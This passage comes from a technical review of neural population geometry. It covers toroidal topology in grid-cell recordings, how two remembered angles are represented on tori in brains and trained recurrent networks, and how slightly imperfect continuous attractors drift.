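A torus in six or more dimensions cannot be seen directly, so researchers look for its holes using a method called persistent cohomology. They place a small ball around every recorded state and expand all the balls together. Holes appear when the balls meet and fill in as the balls keep growing. A bar for each hole runs from the radius at which the hole appears to the radius at which it closes, and the full set of bars is called the barcode.

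Twelve points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 start as 12 separate pieces. When the balls around them reach a radius of 0.26, neighbouring balls touch, which merges the pieces into one and forms a loop. The loop lasts until the balls reach the centre of the circle, at a radius of 1, so its bar is long. In noisy data, small gaps between points also produce loops, but these usually fill in soon after they appear.

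Dimension 0 of the barcode counts separate pieces, dimension 1 counts loops, and dimension 2 counts enclosed cavities. A hollow torus has one piece, two loops (one around the tube and one around the central hole), and one cavity inside the tube. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* (Kang, Xu and Morozov, 2021) recovered the expected patterns from three kinds of simulated cells.

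| Simulated population | Shape | Long bars in dimension 0 | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-direction cells | Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One module of grid cells | Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Grid cells also tuned to head direction | Three-dimensional torus | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In these simulations, about 20 idealised grid cells were enough to find the two loops reliably, but realistic spiking noise raised the number to about 80. If the firing fields were too irregular, adding cells no longer helped.

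Persistent homology, a closely related method, gives the same barcode. But cohomology also assigns each state an angle along each loop, so researchers can plot where on the torus each cell fires.

### Six modules in three rats

In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded 7,671 units in three rats with Neuropixels probes. They identified six grid modules and focused on "pure" grid cells, which respond to position but not strongly to head direction. They recorded between 65 and 149 of these cells per module while the rats foraged for crumbs in an open box.

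Gardner and colleagues first smoothed the spikes, removed moments when the rat moved slower than 2.5 centimetres per second, and kept the 15,000 moments with the highest average firing. They reduced the activity at these moments to six principal components and then to 1,200 representative points. For comparison, they shifted each cell's spikes by a random amount of time, which destroys the coordination between cells, and repeated the analysis 1,000 times.

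All six modules had the four long bars of a torus, and each bar was longer than any in the shuffled data. The two angles read from the loops changed across the floor along directions 60 degrees apart, as expected for a triangular grid. In five of the six modules, a cell's firing depended more closely on position on the torus than on the rat's measured position in the box.

Gardner and colleagues chose six components partly because higher components carried little information about position and the torus was clearest with six. This choice agrees with the idealised calculation, but it also limits the analysed states to six dimensions, so the barcode does not independently measure their embedding dimension.

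The torus does not describe everything the cells do. *Speed modulations in grid cell information geometry* treats running speed as a third coordinate and finds that the torus-like surface expands as the animal runs faster. Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024), in *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, found three loops in the activity of a group of cells tuned to both position and head direction. One loop matched the rat's head direction, and the other two matched the axes of the grid.

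### Why sleep matters

A torus can appear in open-box recordings without an attractor. Any population of cells with matching triangular firing patterns should produce one if the recording is long enough and the noise is low enough. Feedforward models can explain these patterns without connections among grid cells. In these models, each cell builds its grid from inputs that already depend on position, such as signals from place cells in the hippocampus.

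To separate the two explanations, Gardner and colleagues looked at situations in which such signals change. They first put the rats on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, where the grid patterns of individual cells were distorted but the torus persisted. After they aligned the coordinates, the average cell's preferred point on the torus was 32 degrees from its point in the open box, compared with 136 degrees in shuffled data. The distortions therefore seem to arise in the mapping between the floor and the torus, while the torus stays the same.

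Sleep removes most outside cues, as it did in the head-direction recordings. Gardner and colleagues found toroidal barcodes in five of the six modules in REM sleep and in four of the six in slow-wave sleep. In these modules, the cells' positions on the torus again stayed close to their waking positions, about 30 degrees away on average. One module showed no torus in either kind of sleep, perhaps because it contained only 72 suitable cells. Another showed a torus in slow-wave sleep only when the analysis was limited to 69 cells that fired in bursts.

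These results count against purely feedforward models because the relations between place cells change across environments and between waking and sleep. If grid cells depended entirely on place cells, the relations between grid cells should change too. Connections among the grid cells would keep those relations fixed. But feedforward signals could still help to form the pattern, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, and the recordings cannot rule out a stable pattern arriving from another brain area.

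Recordings from young rats make a learned feedforward origin less likely. Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026), in *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, found a torus in ten-day-old rat pups, before their eyes and ears open and before they explore. The pups slept during the recordings, according to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, which hosted a seminar on the work. The torus appeared as inhibitory connectivity was increasing, which fits Burak and Fiete's model, in which inhibition between neurons is enough to create the pattern. Gardner and colleagues had suggested that feedforward mechanisms might dominate early in development, before the recurrent connections mature.

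### Other shapes with the same barcode

A torus has one piece, two loops and a cavity, but a sphere with two circles attached has the same barcode, so these features alone do not prove that a shape is a torus. Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou (2025), in *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?*, tested whether the two loops found in Gardner and colleagues' recordings combine to form the surface around the cavity, as they do on a torus, or are unrelated to it.

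Gardner and colleagues had analysed 27 combinations of module and condition, and 24 had toroidal barcodes. Only 17 passed the stricter test. Four of the seven that had toroidal barcodes but failed this test were from sleep, where the evidence against feedforward models is most important. All 15 waking datasets had toroidal barcodes, and 12 passed. Nine of the 12 sleep datasets had toroidal barcodes, and five passed.

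A module's failure on the test is weak evidence against a torus, because Ivshina and colleagues' method is sensitive to noise and they analysed only a subsample of the points. They suggest that some modules had too few cells or mixed different types. The sleep results also do not depend on the barcode alone. The cells kept their waking positions relative to one another, which a different shape would not explain.

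### Shared rhythms

di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, question how much of the torus comes from the grid pattern itself. They replaced the yes-or-no judgement with a score between 0 and 1 for how closely a barcode resembles that of an ideal torus. Then they moved every spike in the open-box recordings by a random amount of time and watched how the score changed.

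Small shifts made little difference. Once the typical shift passed a critical size, between 103 and 484 milliseconds depending on the module, the torus disappeared, although the cells' firing maps still showed regular triangular grids. In one module with 85-centimetre spacing, the critical shift was 294 milliseconds, during which the rat typically moved only about 5 centimetres, too little to blur the map much. The critical shifts were close to the periods of two rhythms in the cells' firing, theta at about 8 cycles a second and eta at about 4.

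Shifting the spikes also destroys any other coordination between cells at this time scale, including any produced by recurrent connections. Rapid movement of the encoded position could also contribute. Norwegian SciTech News (2025) reports that grid cells alternate between tracking the animal's real position and sweeping ahead of it, about 30 degrees to the right and then to the left, ten times a second. A shift of a few hundred milliseconds would mix spikes from different sweeps.

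Simulations support the role of rhythms more directly. Di Sarra and colleagues modelled 75 cells with triangular firing maps and no connections between them. The simulated cells produced barcodes like those in the recordings when they shared a rhythm. Removing the shared rhythm made the barcodes less like those of a torus and more variable from run to run.

The effect depends partly on which moments go into the analysis. Gardner and colleagues had kept the moments with the most activity. In cells without a shared rhythm, high activity often means that several cells happened to fire more than usual, which obscures the pattern. With a shared rhythm, the busiest moments tend to come at its peaks, when the population's activity is more regular. When di Sarra and colleagues chose moments at random, the torus weakened in the real data and in the simulations with rhythms, but became clearer in the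 simulations without them.

Unconnected cells can therefore produce the torus seen in the open box. But the simulated cells take their positions from the path of a moving rat, and a sleeping rat has no such path. Gardner and colleagues also identified slow-wave sleep by its weak theta rhythm, so the torus in slow-wave sleep cannot depend on strong theta, although slower rhythms might have a similar effect. Di Sarra and colleagues limit their conclusions to the open box.

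### A torus from a ring of connections

Recurrent connections could keep grid cells aligned without forming a torus themselves. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* (Benas, Fernandez and Kropff, 2024) simulated 100 grid cells receiving input from 225 cells that each fired in one place. The connections from the input cells changed with experience, while those among the grid cells stayed fixed. In different versions of the model, the fixed connections formed a torus, a ring or an open stripe, or were absent.

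All three arrangements gave the cells matching grids. The population activity had the barcode of a torus in 82 of 100 simulations with a ring of connections and in 76 of 100 with toroidal connections. Without connections, the grids did not line up and the activity did not form a torus. The place inputs supplied the two dimensions of the floor, so the ring only had to align the cells. A toroidal barcode therefore does not show whether the cells are connected in a ring or a torus.

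Comparing neurons instead of moments gave more information about the wiring. Benas and colleagues treated each cell's firing map as a point and looked at the shape formed by all 100 cells. The points had the barcode of a ring in 86 per cent of the simulations with ring connections, and the barcode of a stripe in 97 per cent of those with stripe connections. With toroidal connections, the method found the complete barcode of a torus in only 27 of 100 simulations. It usually missed the cavity, probably because there were too few cells.

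The ring model has not explained the torus in sleep, because Benas and colleagues constructed the model's states from average activity at each place while the inputs were present. Without those inputs, the usual symmetry argument implies that a ring of connections would have only one slow direction, so its activity would be expected to form a ring. Benas and colleagues cite an experiment in which mice ran on a wheel in darkness and entorhinal activity cycled over periods of tens of seconds to minutes, which they see as a possible sign of one-dimensional wiring. But Hermansen and colleagues found a torus in other mice running on a wheel, and the cells kept the same positions on it as in an open box.

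### A record of position, without a delay

All this evidence concerns either current position or activity during sleep. The rats did not have to remember a location through a delay and then report it. In the waking recordings, Gardner and colleagues excluded the moments when a rat was nearly still, which is when an attractor would have to hold its position without updating it. Their results therefore do not show how long activity stays at one point on the torus.

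Hermansen and colleagues found some evidence of drift in recordings from mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed while a screen showed a virtual straight track. The activity moved over the whole torus, although the track had only one dimension. Its alignment with the track sometimes drifted or jumped, while the cells kept their relative positions, including in darkness, as Burak and Fiete had predicted. But the mice were running, so errors in estimating their own movement could have caused the drift, as in the turning flies.

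A more direct test of memory would have an animal stop in darkness for a few seconds while the experimenters tracked the position of its grid-cell activity on the torus. Burak and Fiete's figures imply that, in a network of 10,000 neurons with a grid spacing of 48 centimetres, the stored position would typically drift only about 2 centimetres in three seconds, so the test would need very accurate decoding.

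## Remembering two values at once, 2021 to 2025

A person who sees two tilted lines in turn and then has to reproduce both must remember the first line's angle while taking in the second's. A rat's position on the floor also takes two numbers, but the rat never has to hold one in memory while taking in the other. If both lines appear at the same place, they excite nearly the same sensory neurons and reach the memory circuit through the same connections, so the second line could overwrite the first.

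A single ring attractor can hold only one angle. If the first line is at 50 degrees and the second at 53, the second input pulls the bump towards 53 degrees and the first value is lost. A circuit that added the two inputs would do little better. Orientations repeat every 180 degrees, so modellers usually represent each one as an arrow pointing at twice the angle. The arrows for 50 and 53 degrees point at 100 and 106 degrees. If each has length 1, their sum points at 103 degrees and has length 1.997. Two lines at 51.5 degrees would give the same direction and a length of 2. The 3-degree difference between the lines would change only the sum's length, by 0.14 per cent, and the sum would not show which line came first.

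### Two orientations in a trained network

Cueva, Ardalan and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables*, trained RNNs of 100 fully connected units to solve this problem. Both lines arrived through the same 32 input units, with the same weights, and each input unit had its own preferred orientation. A delay of variable length followed each line. Signals then cued the network to report the two orientations one after the other, each as the cosine and sine of twice the angle. A trial lasted 50 time constants, too long for the slow decay of individual units to preserve the orientations.

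During the first delay, the states settled onto a ring. Two principal components explained 92 per cent of the variance, and the participation ratio, which measures embedding dimension, was near 2. The ratio rose to near 4 after the second line. At the end of the second delay, three components explained 74 per cent of the variance and four explained 93 per cent.

Two angles that each wrap around form a torus, so the intrinsic dimension rose from 1 to 2. When Cueva and colleagues plotted the states along the first three components, the states appeared to lie on the surface of a doughnut, with one orientation running around the hole and the other around the tube. Over time, the surface seemed to pass through itself, and the two orientations swapped places. The apparent crossing came from leaving out the fourth dimension. The surface cannot cross itself in the full state space because, when inputs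 are constant, the network's present state determines its future, so two trajectories that met would have to follow the same path from then on.

### Doughnuts and Clifford tori

Let $\theta$ and $\phi$ be two angles that each go once around a circle. For line orientations, they are twice the angles of the lines. A doughnut whose tube has radius 1, with the middle of the tube at a distance of 2 from the centre of the hole, consists of the points

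$$\big((2+\cos\phi)\cos\theta,\;(2+\cos\phi)\sin\theta,\;\sin\phi\big)$$

A Clifford torus is the product of two circles, each in its own plane. With circles of radius 1, its points are

$$(\cos\theta,\;\sin\theta,\;\cos\phi,\;\sin\phi)$$

On the doughnut, changing $\theta$ by 10 degrees moves the state by $2(2+\cos\phi)\sin 5^\circ$. This distance is 0.52 on the outer edge, where $\phi$ is 0, and 0.17 on the inner edge, where $\phi$ is 180 degrees. The same change in the first remembered angle therefore changes activity three times as much when the second angle is 0 as when it is 180 degrees. On the Clifford torus, a 10-degree change in either angle always moves the state by 0.17.

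If noise shifts the state by a typical distance of 0.1 in every direction, the error in $\theta$ on the doughnut ranges from 1.9 to 5.7 degrees, and the error in $\phi$ is always 5.7 degrees. A Clifford torus enlarged to have the same total variance as the doughnut gives an error of 3.6 degrees for both angles, whatever their values.

| | Doughnut with radii 2 and 1 | Clifford torus with unit circles | Trained network after both lines |
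|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 2.4 | 4 | Near 4 |
| Variance in three components | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Movement for 10° in $\theta$ | 0.17 to 0.52 | 0.17 | |
| Movement for 10° in $\phi$ | 0.17 | 0.17 | |

Topological methods cannot distinguish the two shapes, because one can be stretched into the other without cutting or gluing, so both have the barcode of a torus. The lengths of the bars depend on the sizes of the loops, but a product of two unequal circles would also have unequal loops. The toroidal barcodes of grid cells therefore don't show which of the two shapes their activity forms. In the idealised three-wave formula, the grid-cell torus is also undistorted, because a step of a given length across the floor changes the activity by the same amount everywhere.

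Cueva and colleagues used two geometric tests instead. They fixed one orientation, varied the other to trace out a ring, and found the plane that best fit the ring. On a Clifford torus, the rings traced by varying one orientation all lie in parallel planes, and every direction in these planes is at right angles to every direction in the planes for the other orientation. On a doughnut, the rings around the hole lie in horizontal planes, but the rings around the tube lie in upright planes that turn as $\theta$ changes, and each upright plane shares a direction with the horizontal ones.

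The trained network passed both tests. Angles between the components for different orientations clustered around 90 degrees. To test for parallel planes, Cueva and colleagues tried to reconstruct the components of one ring from those of another. The reconstruction error was near 0 for rings of the same orientation and near 1 for rings of different orientations. The network did not show this pattern early in training. Networks with other response functions, noise levels, output formats and learning algorithms gave similar results.

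Cueva and colleagues argue that the network adopts this geometry because it has to recall both lines equally well and keep them from interfering. The form of the output may also contribute. In one version, the network reported both orientations at once, as two cosines and two sines. None of these four signals is a weighted sum of the others, so a linear readout can produce them only if the activity spans at least four dimensions during the report. The activity therefore can't form a doughnut in three dimensions at that point, whatever the noise. But the planes don't have to be orthogonal, and the activity could have a different shape earlier in the delay.

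### Moving the first memory

Most units in the trained network were tuned to only one of the two lines at any time. Among units tuned to the same line, those with similar preferred orientations excited each other and those with different ones inhibited each other, as in a ring attractor. Units tuned to different lines did not show this pattern. The network had therefore developed something like two separate rings, instead of a sheet with a unit for every pair of orientations.

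Even with two rings, the second line could overwrite the first if its input reached the ring that holds the first. Cueva and colleagues found that units changed their tuning between the delays, although the weights were fixed. During the first delay, each unit tuned to the first line received excitation from inputs with similar preferred orientations. During the second delay, the units holding the second line had these matching input connections, and the units holding the first line no longer did. The network had moved the first memory to a pattern of activity that the inputs could not easily disturb, which left the original pattern free for the second line.

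This gives a dynamic code a use besides keeping time. Cueva and colleagues argue that such codes are generally necessary when several inputs enter a memory through shared connections. Other solutions exist if the network can block its inputs, but blocking them does not by itself help when the network must also remember the second stimulus.

### Noise, order and human errors

In a 2017 experiment by Ding and colleagues, people saw two lines at orientations such as 50 and 53 degrees and reported both from memory. The two reports on a trial were correlated and tended to be too far apart. The memory of each line shifted away from the other by the same amount, so the error could not come only from the first line altering how people saw the second. Ding and colleagues proposed that people remember which line was further clockwise more reliably than they remember the exact orientations, and use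 the first memory to constrain the others.

Cueva and colleagues tested this idea with three kinds of network. The first kind reported only the two orientations. When they tested it with noise on lines at 50 and 53 degrees, its answers formed a round cloud centred on the correct values, whether or not it had trained with noise. The second kind also reported which line was further clockwise but trained without noise, and its answers formed the same round cloud. Only the third kind, trained with both noise and the order judgement, gave answers that were correlated and pushed apart like people's.

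Noise makes the order hard to report when the orientations are nearly equal. Training then shifts both memories away from the line $\theta=\phi$, where a small disturbance could reverse the order. Noise in the second delay alone produced the effect, so the explanation does not require noise in vision or movement. The result shows that these two conditions are enough to produce the errors in this kind of network, but other constraints on training might produce similar ones. It also shows that a network can perform a task well without making the mistakes people make.

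The order judgement distorted the torus. The planes for the two lines were still nearly orthogonal, though less so than before, and the planes for different values of the same line were no longer parallel. Cueva and colleagues argue that a flat boundary can separate the two orders on a Clifford torus, but this works only if the lines come from a limited range, such as 90 degrees. Turning both lines by the same amount does not change their order, but any weighted sum of the four coordinates averages to zero over all such turns. No weighted sum can therefore stay above a threshold for every clockwise pair and below it for every counterclockwise pair. A linear readout of order needs activity that depends on both angles together, such as $\sin(\phi-\theta)$. This is probably one reason why the network did not keep the perfect Clifford torus.

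### Stable and switching neurons in mice

Recordings from the mouse auditory cortex suggest a simple mechanism for moving a memory out of the way of new input. Libby and Buschman recorded 522 neurons in seven mice for *Rotational Dynamics Reduce Interference Between Sensory and Memory Representations*, a 2019 preprint published in a journal in 2021. The mice heard 1,500 four-chord sequences a day for four days. Sequences that began with chords A and B usually continued with C, and those that began with X and Y usually continued with C*. On a fifth of trials, the third chord was the unexpected one.

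Libby and Buschman trained a classifier to distinguish A from X while the first chord was playing. They used its weights to define a sensory axis, a direction in state space along which the two chords differ. As the mice learned the sequences, the angle between this axis and the one that separated C from C* fell from 94 to 77 degrees. The third chord then partly overwrote the first on the sensory axis. If the mice heard A but then the unexpected C*, activity shifted to the side for X.

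The correct memory survived along another axis, where a classifier trained during the third chord could still identify whether the sequence had begun with A or X. On the fourth day, this axis was at 94 degrees to the axis for the third chord, so the new sound hardly affected the memory. Most of the neurons fell into two broad groups. Stable neurons kept their preference for A or X, and switching neurons reversed it.

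One neuron of each kind is enough to show how this rotates the code. If each neuron's firing is measured relative to its average, and both neurons fire more for A than for X while the first chord is playing, the states are (1, 1) for A and (−1, −1) for X. After the switching neuron reverses its preference, the states are (1, −1) for A and (−1, 1) for X. The line between these states is at right angles to the line between the earlier ones. If the next chord raises both rates by 0.8, the memory of A moves from (1, −1) to (1.8, −0.2), but the difference between the two rates is still 2.

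In Quanta Magazine's *The Brain ‘Rotates’ Memories to Save Them From New Sensations* (2021), Buschman compared this to turning a full sheet of paper 90 degrees and writing in the margins. The article also reports that this arrangement needed fewer neurons and less energy than the alternatives in the researchers' models. But the evidence concerns a choice between two chords, and the mice did not have to report anything. It shows that a population can rotate a memory away from new input, but does not show that it can do so for a whole range of values without losing precision.

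### Protecting one angle from a distractor

*Overcoming sensory-memory interference in working memory circuits*, a March 2025 preprint by Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday, Cueva and colleagues, extends the idea to continuous values. In its task, a network had to remember one angle while ignoring another that appeared during the delay. Networks trained without distractors remembered a single angle to within 10 degrees on average but made many errors when a distractor appeared.

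Zahorodnii and colleagues designed four ring networks that each protected the memory differently. In one, an active memory closes a gate that the input has to pass through. In another, the connections within the ring are so much stronger than the input that a distractor can barely move the bump. In the other two, a unit's preferred angle can differ between the input and the memory, so the incoming pattern no longer matches the bump. The difference is random in one of these networks, and in the other it is either zero or exactly 180 degrees, depending on the unit.

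That last design is a continuous version of stable and switching neurons. Suppose 55 per cent of the units are stable and 45 per cent invert their preference. An input pushes the inverting units towards the opposite side of the ring, which cancels most of the push on the stable ones. The net push is 10 per cent of what it would be if all the units were stable. This weak push can still determine where a bump forms, and once the bump is there, the ring's own connections hold it in place.

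The networks could combine these solutions in any proportion. In 20 networks trained with distractors, tuning changes reduced the match between the input and the memory to about 6 per cent of its original strength. The input connections in these networks were a little under half as strong as the recurrent ones. The units' changes in preference were spread over the whole range, as in the design with random mismatches.

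Neurons in monkeys followed a different pattern. Zahorodnii and colleagues analysed two sets of recordings from the medial superior temporal area, which processes visual motion and also shows memory activity. Between the cue and the delay, some neurons kept their preferred direction of motion, others reversed it, and fewer fell in between. Of the models they compared, one that combined inversion with a gate fit the recordings best. The correlations between pairs of neurons also changed with the remembered direction, as they would if a bump of activity were drifting.

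The evidence for the gate comes mainly from behaviour. In an earlier experiment, monkeys made more errors when a distractor was 45 degrees from the remembered location than when it was 135 or 180 degrees away. The inverting network without a gate produced the opposite pattern, and adding a gate corrected it. But the neural recordings came from an experiment on motion, and the errors came from a different one on location. A gate that shuts out new input would also have to reopen when the animal needs to remember a second item.

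### Sequences in the monkey prefrontal cortex

To remember several locations in order, monkeys have to add each new one to memory. In *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex* (2022), Xie, Hu and colleagues showed two monkeys two or three locations, one at a time, from six positions around a ring. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, the monkeys looked at the same locations in the same order. The researchers recorded 3,609 neurons in one monkey and 1,716 in the other using calcium imaging, which detects neural activity as changes in fluorescence.

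For each neuron, Xie and colleagues estimated how activity late in the delay depended on the location at each place in the sequence. They then used PCA to find three planes, one for each place. The planes were nearly orthogonal, and the six locations formed a ring in each. A decoder for the first or second location also worked on sequences not used in training and on sequences of a different length. In three-item sequences, the arrangement was clearer in one monkey than in the other.

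The groups of neurons that contributed to the separate planes overlapped considerably. In the first monkey, between 32 and 38 per cent of the neurons contributed to each plane. Many of the neurons that contributed to more than one plane preferred different locations in each, so a neuron might respond most to one location when it came first and to another when it came second. As in Cueva and colleagues' network, the same stimulus can therefore produce a different pattern of activity depending on what is already in memory. However, at any one time the network mostly held each line in its own units, whereas the monkeys' neurons often carried several items at once.

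With three separate rings, the memory would have an intrinsic dimension of 3 and an embedding dimension of 6. The rings in the recordings shrank from the first item to the last, which lowers the participation ratio. Three flat rings with radii of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 have a ratio of 5.2, compared with 6 for equal rings. Neighbouring locations are also closer together on a smaller ring, and the monkeys recalled the later items less accurately.

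The planes were not perfectly orthogonal, and the remaining overlap matched the monkeys' mistakes. The planes for neighbouring items overlapped more than those for the first and third, and the planes for the second and third overlapped most. When the monkeys confused the order of items, they usually confused neighbouring ones, and they did so more often later in the sequence. On error trials the rings were small and hard to detect. These are correlations, since Xie and colleagues did not alter the activity to see whether the errors changed.

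The evidence for a higher-dimensional Clifford torus is also incomplete. The analysis modelled activity as a sum of separate contributions from each item, so it was not designed to detect whether one location distorted the ring for another. Six positions cannot establish that a ring is continuous, and no sequence repeated a position, so some combinations were missing. The planes were stable during the delay, but a decoder trained on delay activity failed when the monkeys were viewing or reporting the locations, so the code changed both before and after the delay.

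Brain rhythms may help keep the items apart. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Oscillatory control over representational geometry of sequence working memory*, recorded from monkeys remembering two items. The relation between spikes and the phase of the theta rhythm was specific to each item's place in the sequence and its memory subspace, and it broke down on error trials. The rhythm may therefore direct each item to its own subspace, although a disturbance in the memory could also disturb the rhythm.

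### Selecting one of two colours

When two memories are kept in separate planes and only one is needed, a fixed readout for one plane would miss a value stored in the other. In *Shared mechanisms underlie the control of working memory and attention* (2021), Panichello and Buschman studied how the prefrontal cortex might solve this problem. Two monkeys saw two coloured squares at once, one above the other. After a delay, a cue indicated which colour to report, and after a second delay the monkeys chose it on a colour wheel with an eye movement. The wheel's rotation was random on each trial, so they could not plan the movement in advance.

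Before the cue, activity in the prefrontal cortex represented the colours of the upper and lower squares in two planes, at a median angle of 79.1 degrees to each other. After the cue, the planes for a selected upper colour and a selected lower colour were 20.1 degrees apart. The same colour produced similar activity whichever square it came from, so one readout could work for both. The planes were less well aligned on trials with inaccurate reports.

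The angle of 79.1 degrees does not establish a Clifford torus, because Panichello and Buschman measured it after reducing the activity to three dimensions, where two planes always share a line, like a wall and a floor. They also defined the planes using the full set of neurons and projected each item's colours onto the other item's plane. There the colours spanned an area of 35.2 units, compared with 86.1 in their own plane. If the planes were fully orthogonal, the projected area would be close to zero, apart from noise. The two memories were well separated but still overlapped, and 31 to 35 per cent of the neurons that carried one item's colour also carried the other's.

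The monkeys' reports were off by an average of 51.8 degrees with two colours and 38.1 degrees with one, while guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees. Panichello and Buschman attribute the larger error with two colours to interference. The squares appeared at different places, so the separation of their colours in the prefrontal cortex could have begun in the visual input. The task therefore does not show how the brain separates two values that arrive through the same connections.

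*A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity* (Piwek, Stokes and Summerfield, 2023) trained 30 networks on a similar task. The planes were nearly perpendicular before the cue and averaged 5.7 degrees apart after it. The networks were trained only to report the right colour and developed this change on their own. But each location had its own set of input units, so the two colours were already separated at the start.

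Piwek and colleagues found that the selected memories moved into parallel planes only when a network had to hold the selected colour for several steps after the cue. A common readout was therefore not enough to produce this arrangement, and they suggest that it makes the memory more robust during the wait. Training monkeys to respond immediately after the cue could show whether the same applies to the prefrontal cortex.

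### A torus that changes shape during recall

Pellegrino and Chadwick trained an RNN to receive two angles in turn and repeat them in the same order after a delay. Each angle entered as a cosine and a sine through the same two input channels. At any moment between the first and second angles, the network's states lay on a ring, and at any moment after the second, they lay on a torus. Pellegrino and Chadwick prove that the dimension of this torus during the delay equals the number of items, so remembering three angles requires a three-dimensional torus. For the best encoding, the torus also must not pass through itself, because otherwise two different sets of memories would share a state.

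Unlike a Clifford torus, their torus was not flat. They measured its Gaussian curvature, which is positive where a surface bends like a ball, negative where it bends like a saddle, and zero where it could lie flat without stretching. On a doughnut with radii 2 and 1, the curvature is 1/3 on the outer edge and −1 on the inner edge. The trained network's torus also had regions of positive and negative curvature. This does not show that it is shaped like a doughnut, because the total curvature of any torus is zero, so any torus that is not flat everywhere must have both.

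Curvature is a stricter test of independence than the angle between planes. If each remembered angle had its own ring in its own set of directions, and neither ring depended on the other remembered angle, the torus would have zero curvature even if both rings were bent and uneven. The curvature in Pellegrino and Chadwick's network therefore means the two memories affected each other's representation. Cueva and colleagues' network could have had some curvature too, since its planes were only approximately orthogonal and parallel. The networks also had different inputs and delays. Pellegrino and Chadwick's delays lasted at most 3.5 time constants, which makes their network a weaker test of long-term stability.

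The torus kept its shape during the delay and changed shape during recall. While the network reported the first angle, the torus shrank along the direction for the second. It then shrank along the direction for the first while the network reported the second. The directions that encoded the angle being reported also lined up with the readout. The network could not erase the second angle while reporting the first, because it had to report the second angle next.

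In the colour task, the monkeys' prefrontal cortex seems to have kept the colour they no longer needed. Panichello and Buschman found that selection strengthened the chosen memory without reducing the information about the other one, which stayed in a nearly orthogonal plane. In this task, the prefrontal cortex seems to have relied more on moving the selected memory than on weakening the other one.

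## Approximate attractors in trained networks, 2021 to 2026

A trained network that stores an angle rarely has an exact ring of fixed points. Training stops once the error is small enough, and the weights almost never satisfy the exact equalities that a continuous attractor requires. Sussillo and Barak's network for two pulse heights, which had a sheet of slow points, was an early example. Later studies examine how much of a continuous value such a network can keep, and for how long.

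### Slow manifolds that forget

In *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021) trained 1,524 networks of 1,000 units each. The networks received two stimuli, each followed by a short delay, and then had to report the sum. To see how a network held the first stimulus, Ghazizadeh and Ching stopped trials at the end of the delay and let the network keep running without input for ten times the length of a trial.

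| Mechanism | Where the activity ends up | Networks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fixed point | At a fixed point that encodes the stimulus, where it already was | 703 | 46% |
| Indirect fixed point | At a different fixed point, the same one for every stimulus | 534 | 35% |
| Limit cycle | On a closed loop | 182 | 12% |
| Mixed | At a fixed point or on a loop, depending on the stimulus | 105 | 7% |

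In the indirect networks, the memory lasts only while the activity is on its way to the shared fixed point. Many eigenvalues at that point are close to zero, so the approach is slow. Activity in a single self-exciting unit with a weight just below 1 decays in much the same way. The indirect networks still worked when the delay was increased to about twice its original length, but got gradually worse beyond that. The direct networks could hold the value for as long as necessary.

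The order reversed when Ghazizadeh and Ching added random noise to the first stimulus. Many indirect networks still answered correctly when the noise had more than ten times the variance of the stimulus. Modest noise made the direct networks fail by pushing their activity towards the wrong fixed point.

However, these networks only had to remember which of two handwritten digits, 0 or 1, they had received, not a continuous value. The stimuli were fluctuating signals derived from images of the digits. Fluctuations within a digit carried no information, and a good network averaged them away. A network that stores an angle can do this less freely, because a small shift in the input may reflect a real difference in the angle. The noise also came with the stimulus instead of during the delay, so the result provides little evidence about diffusion along a continuum.

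The shares in the table depend on the settings that Ghazizadeh and Ching tried. Strong random feedback from the outputs favoured direct fixed points, while weak feedback produced only indirect fixed points and limit cycles. The indirect mechanism also arose only when training ignored errors outside the delays and the response. Training required two weighted sums of the firing rates to stay constant during the delays, so the fixed readout was a training target.

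### What a small error leaves behind

For continuous values, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, worked out what happens when the weights of a continuous attractor are slightly wrong. Their first example has two units that inhibit each other:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + [1-x_2]_+, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2 + [1-x_1]_+$$

The brackets set negative values to zero, and time is in units of $\tau$. Every state with $x_1+x_2=1$ and nonnegative activations is a fixed point, so the fixed points form a line segment. The eigenvalues are 0 along the segment and −2 across it, as in Machens, Romo and Brody's memory circuit with $g=1$.

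If the inhibition has strength $g$ instead of exactly 1, the difference $y = x_1-x_2$ changes at the rate $-(1-g)y$ while both units are above threshold, as in that circuit. If $g$ is 0.99, the only fixed point is $y=0$, and every stored value drifts to it. If $g$ is 1.01, that point is unstable, and every other stored value drifts to $y=1$ or $y=-1$. When Ságodi and colleagues allowed small random changes to all four weights, the circuit had one stable point with probability 3/4, had two with probability 1/4, and kept a continuous line with probability zero.

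These two outcomes hardly differ over a short delay, though they are very different in the long run. With either value of $g$, the state moves along the line by at most 0.01 per time constant. If $\tau$ is 100 milliseconds, a three-second delay lasts 30 time constants. In that time, a $g$ of 0.99 reduces a stored value of 1 to 0.74, and a $g$ of 1.01 raises a stored value of 0.74 to 1. Both changes are 13 per cent of the range from −1 to 1.

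To generalise the example, Ságodi and colleagues separate the movement along the manifold from the movement towards it. Let $y$ now stand for the coordinates along the manifold, $z$ for all the other coordinates, and $\varepsilon$ for the size of the error in the network's equations. Near the manifold,

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \varepsilon\,A(y,z,\varepsilon), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = B(y,z,\varepsilon)$$

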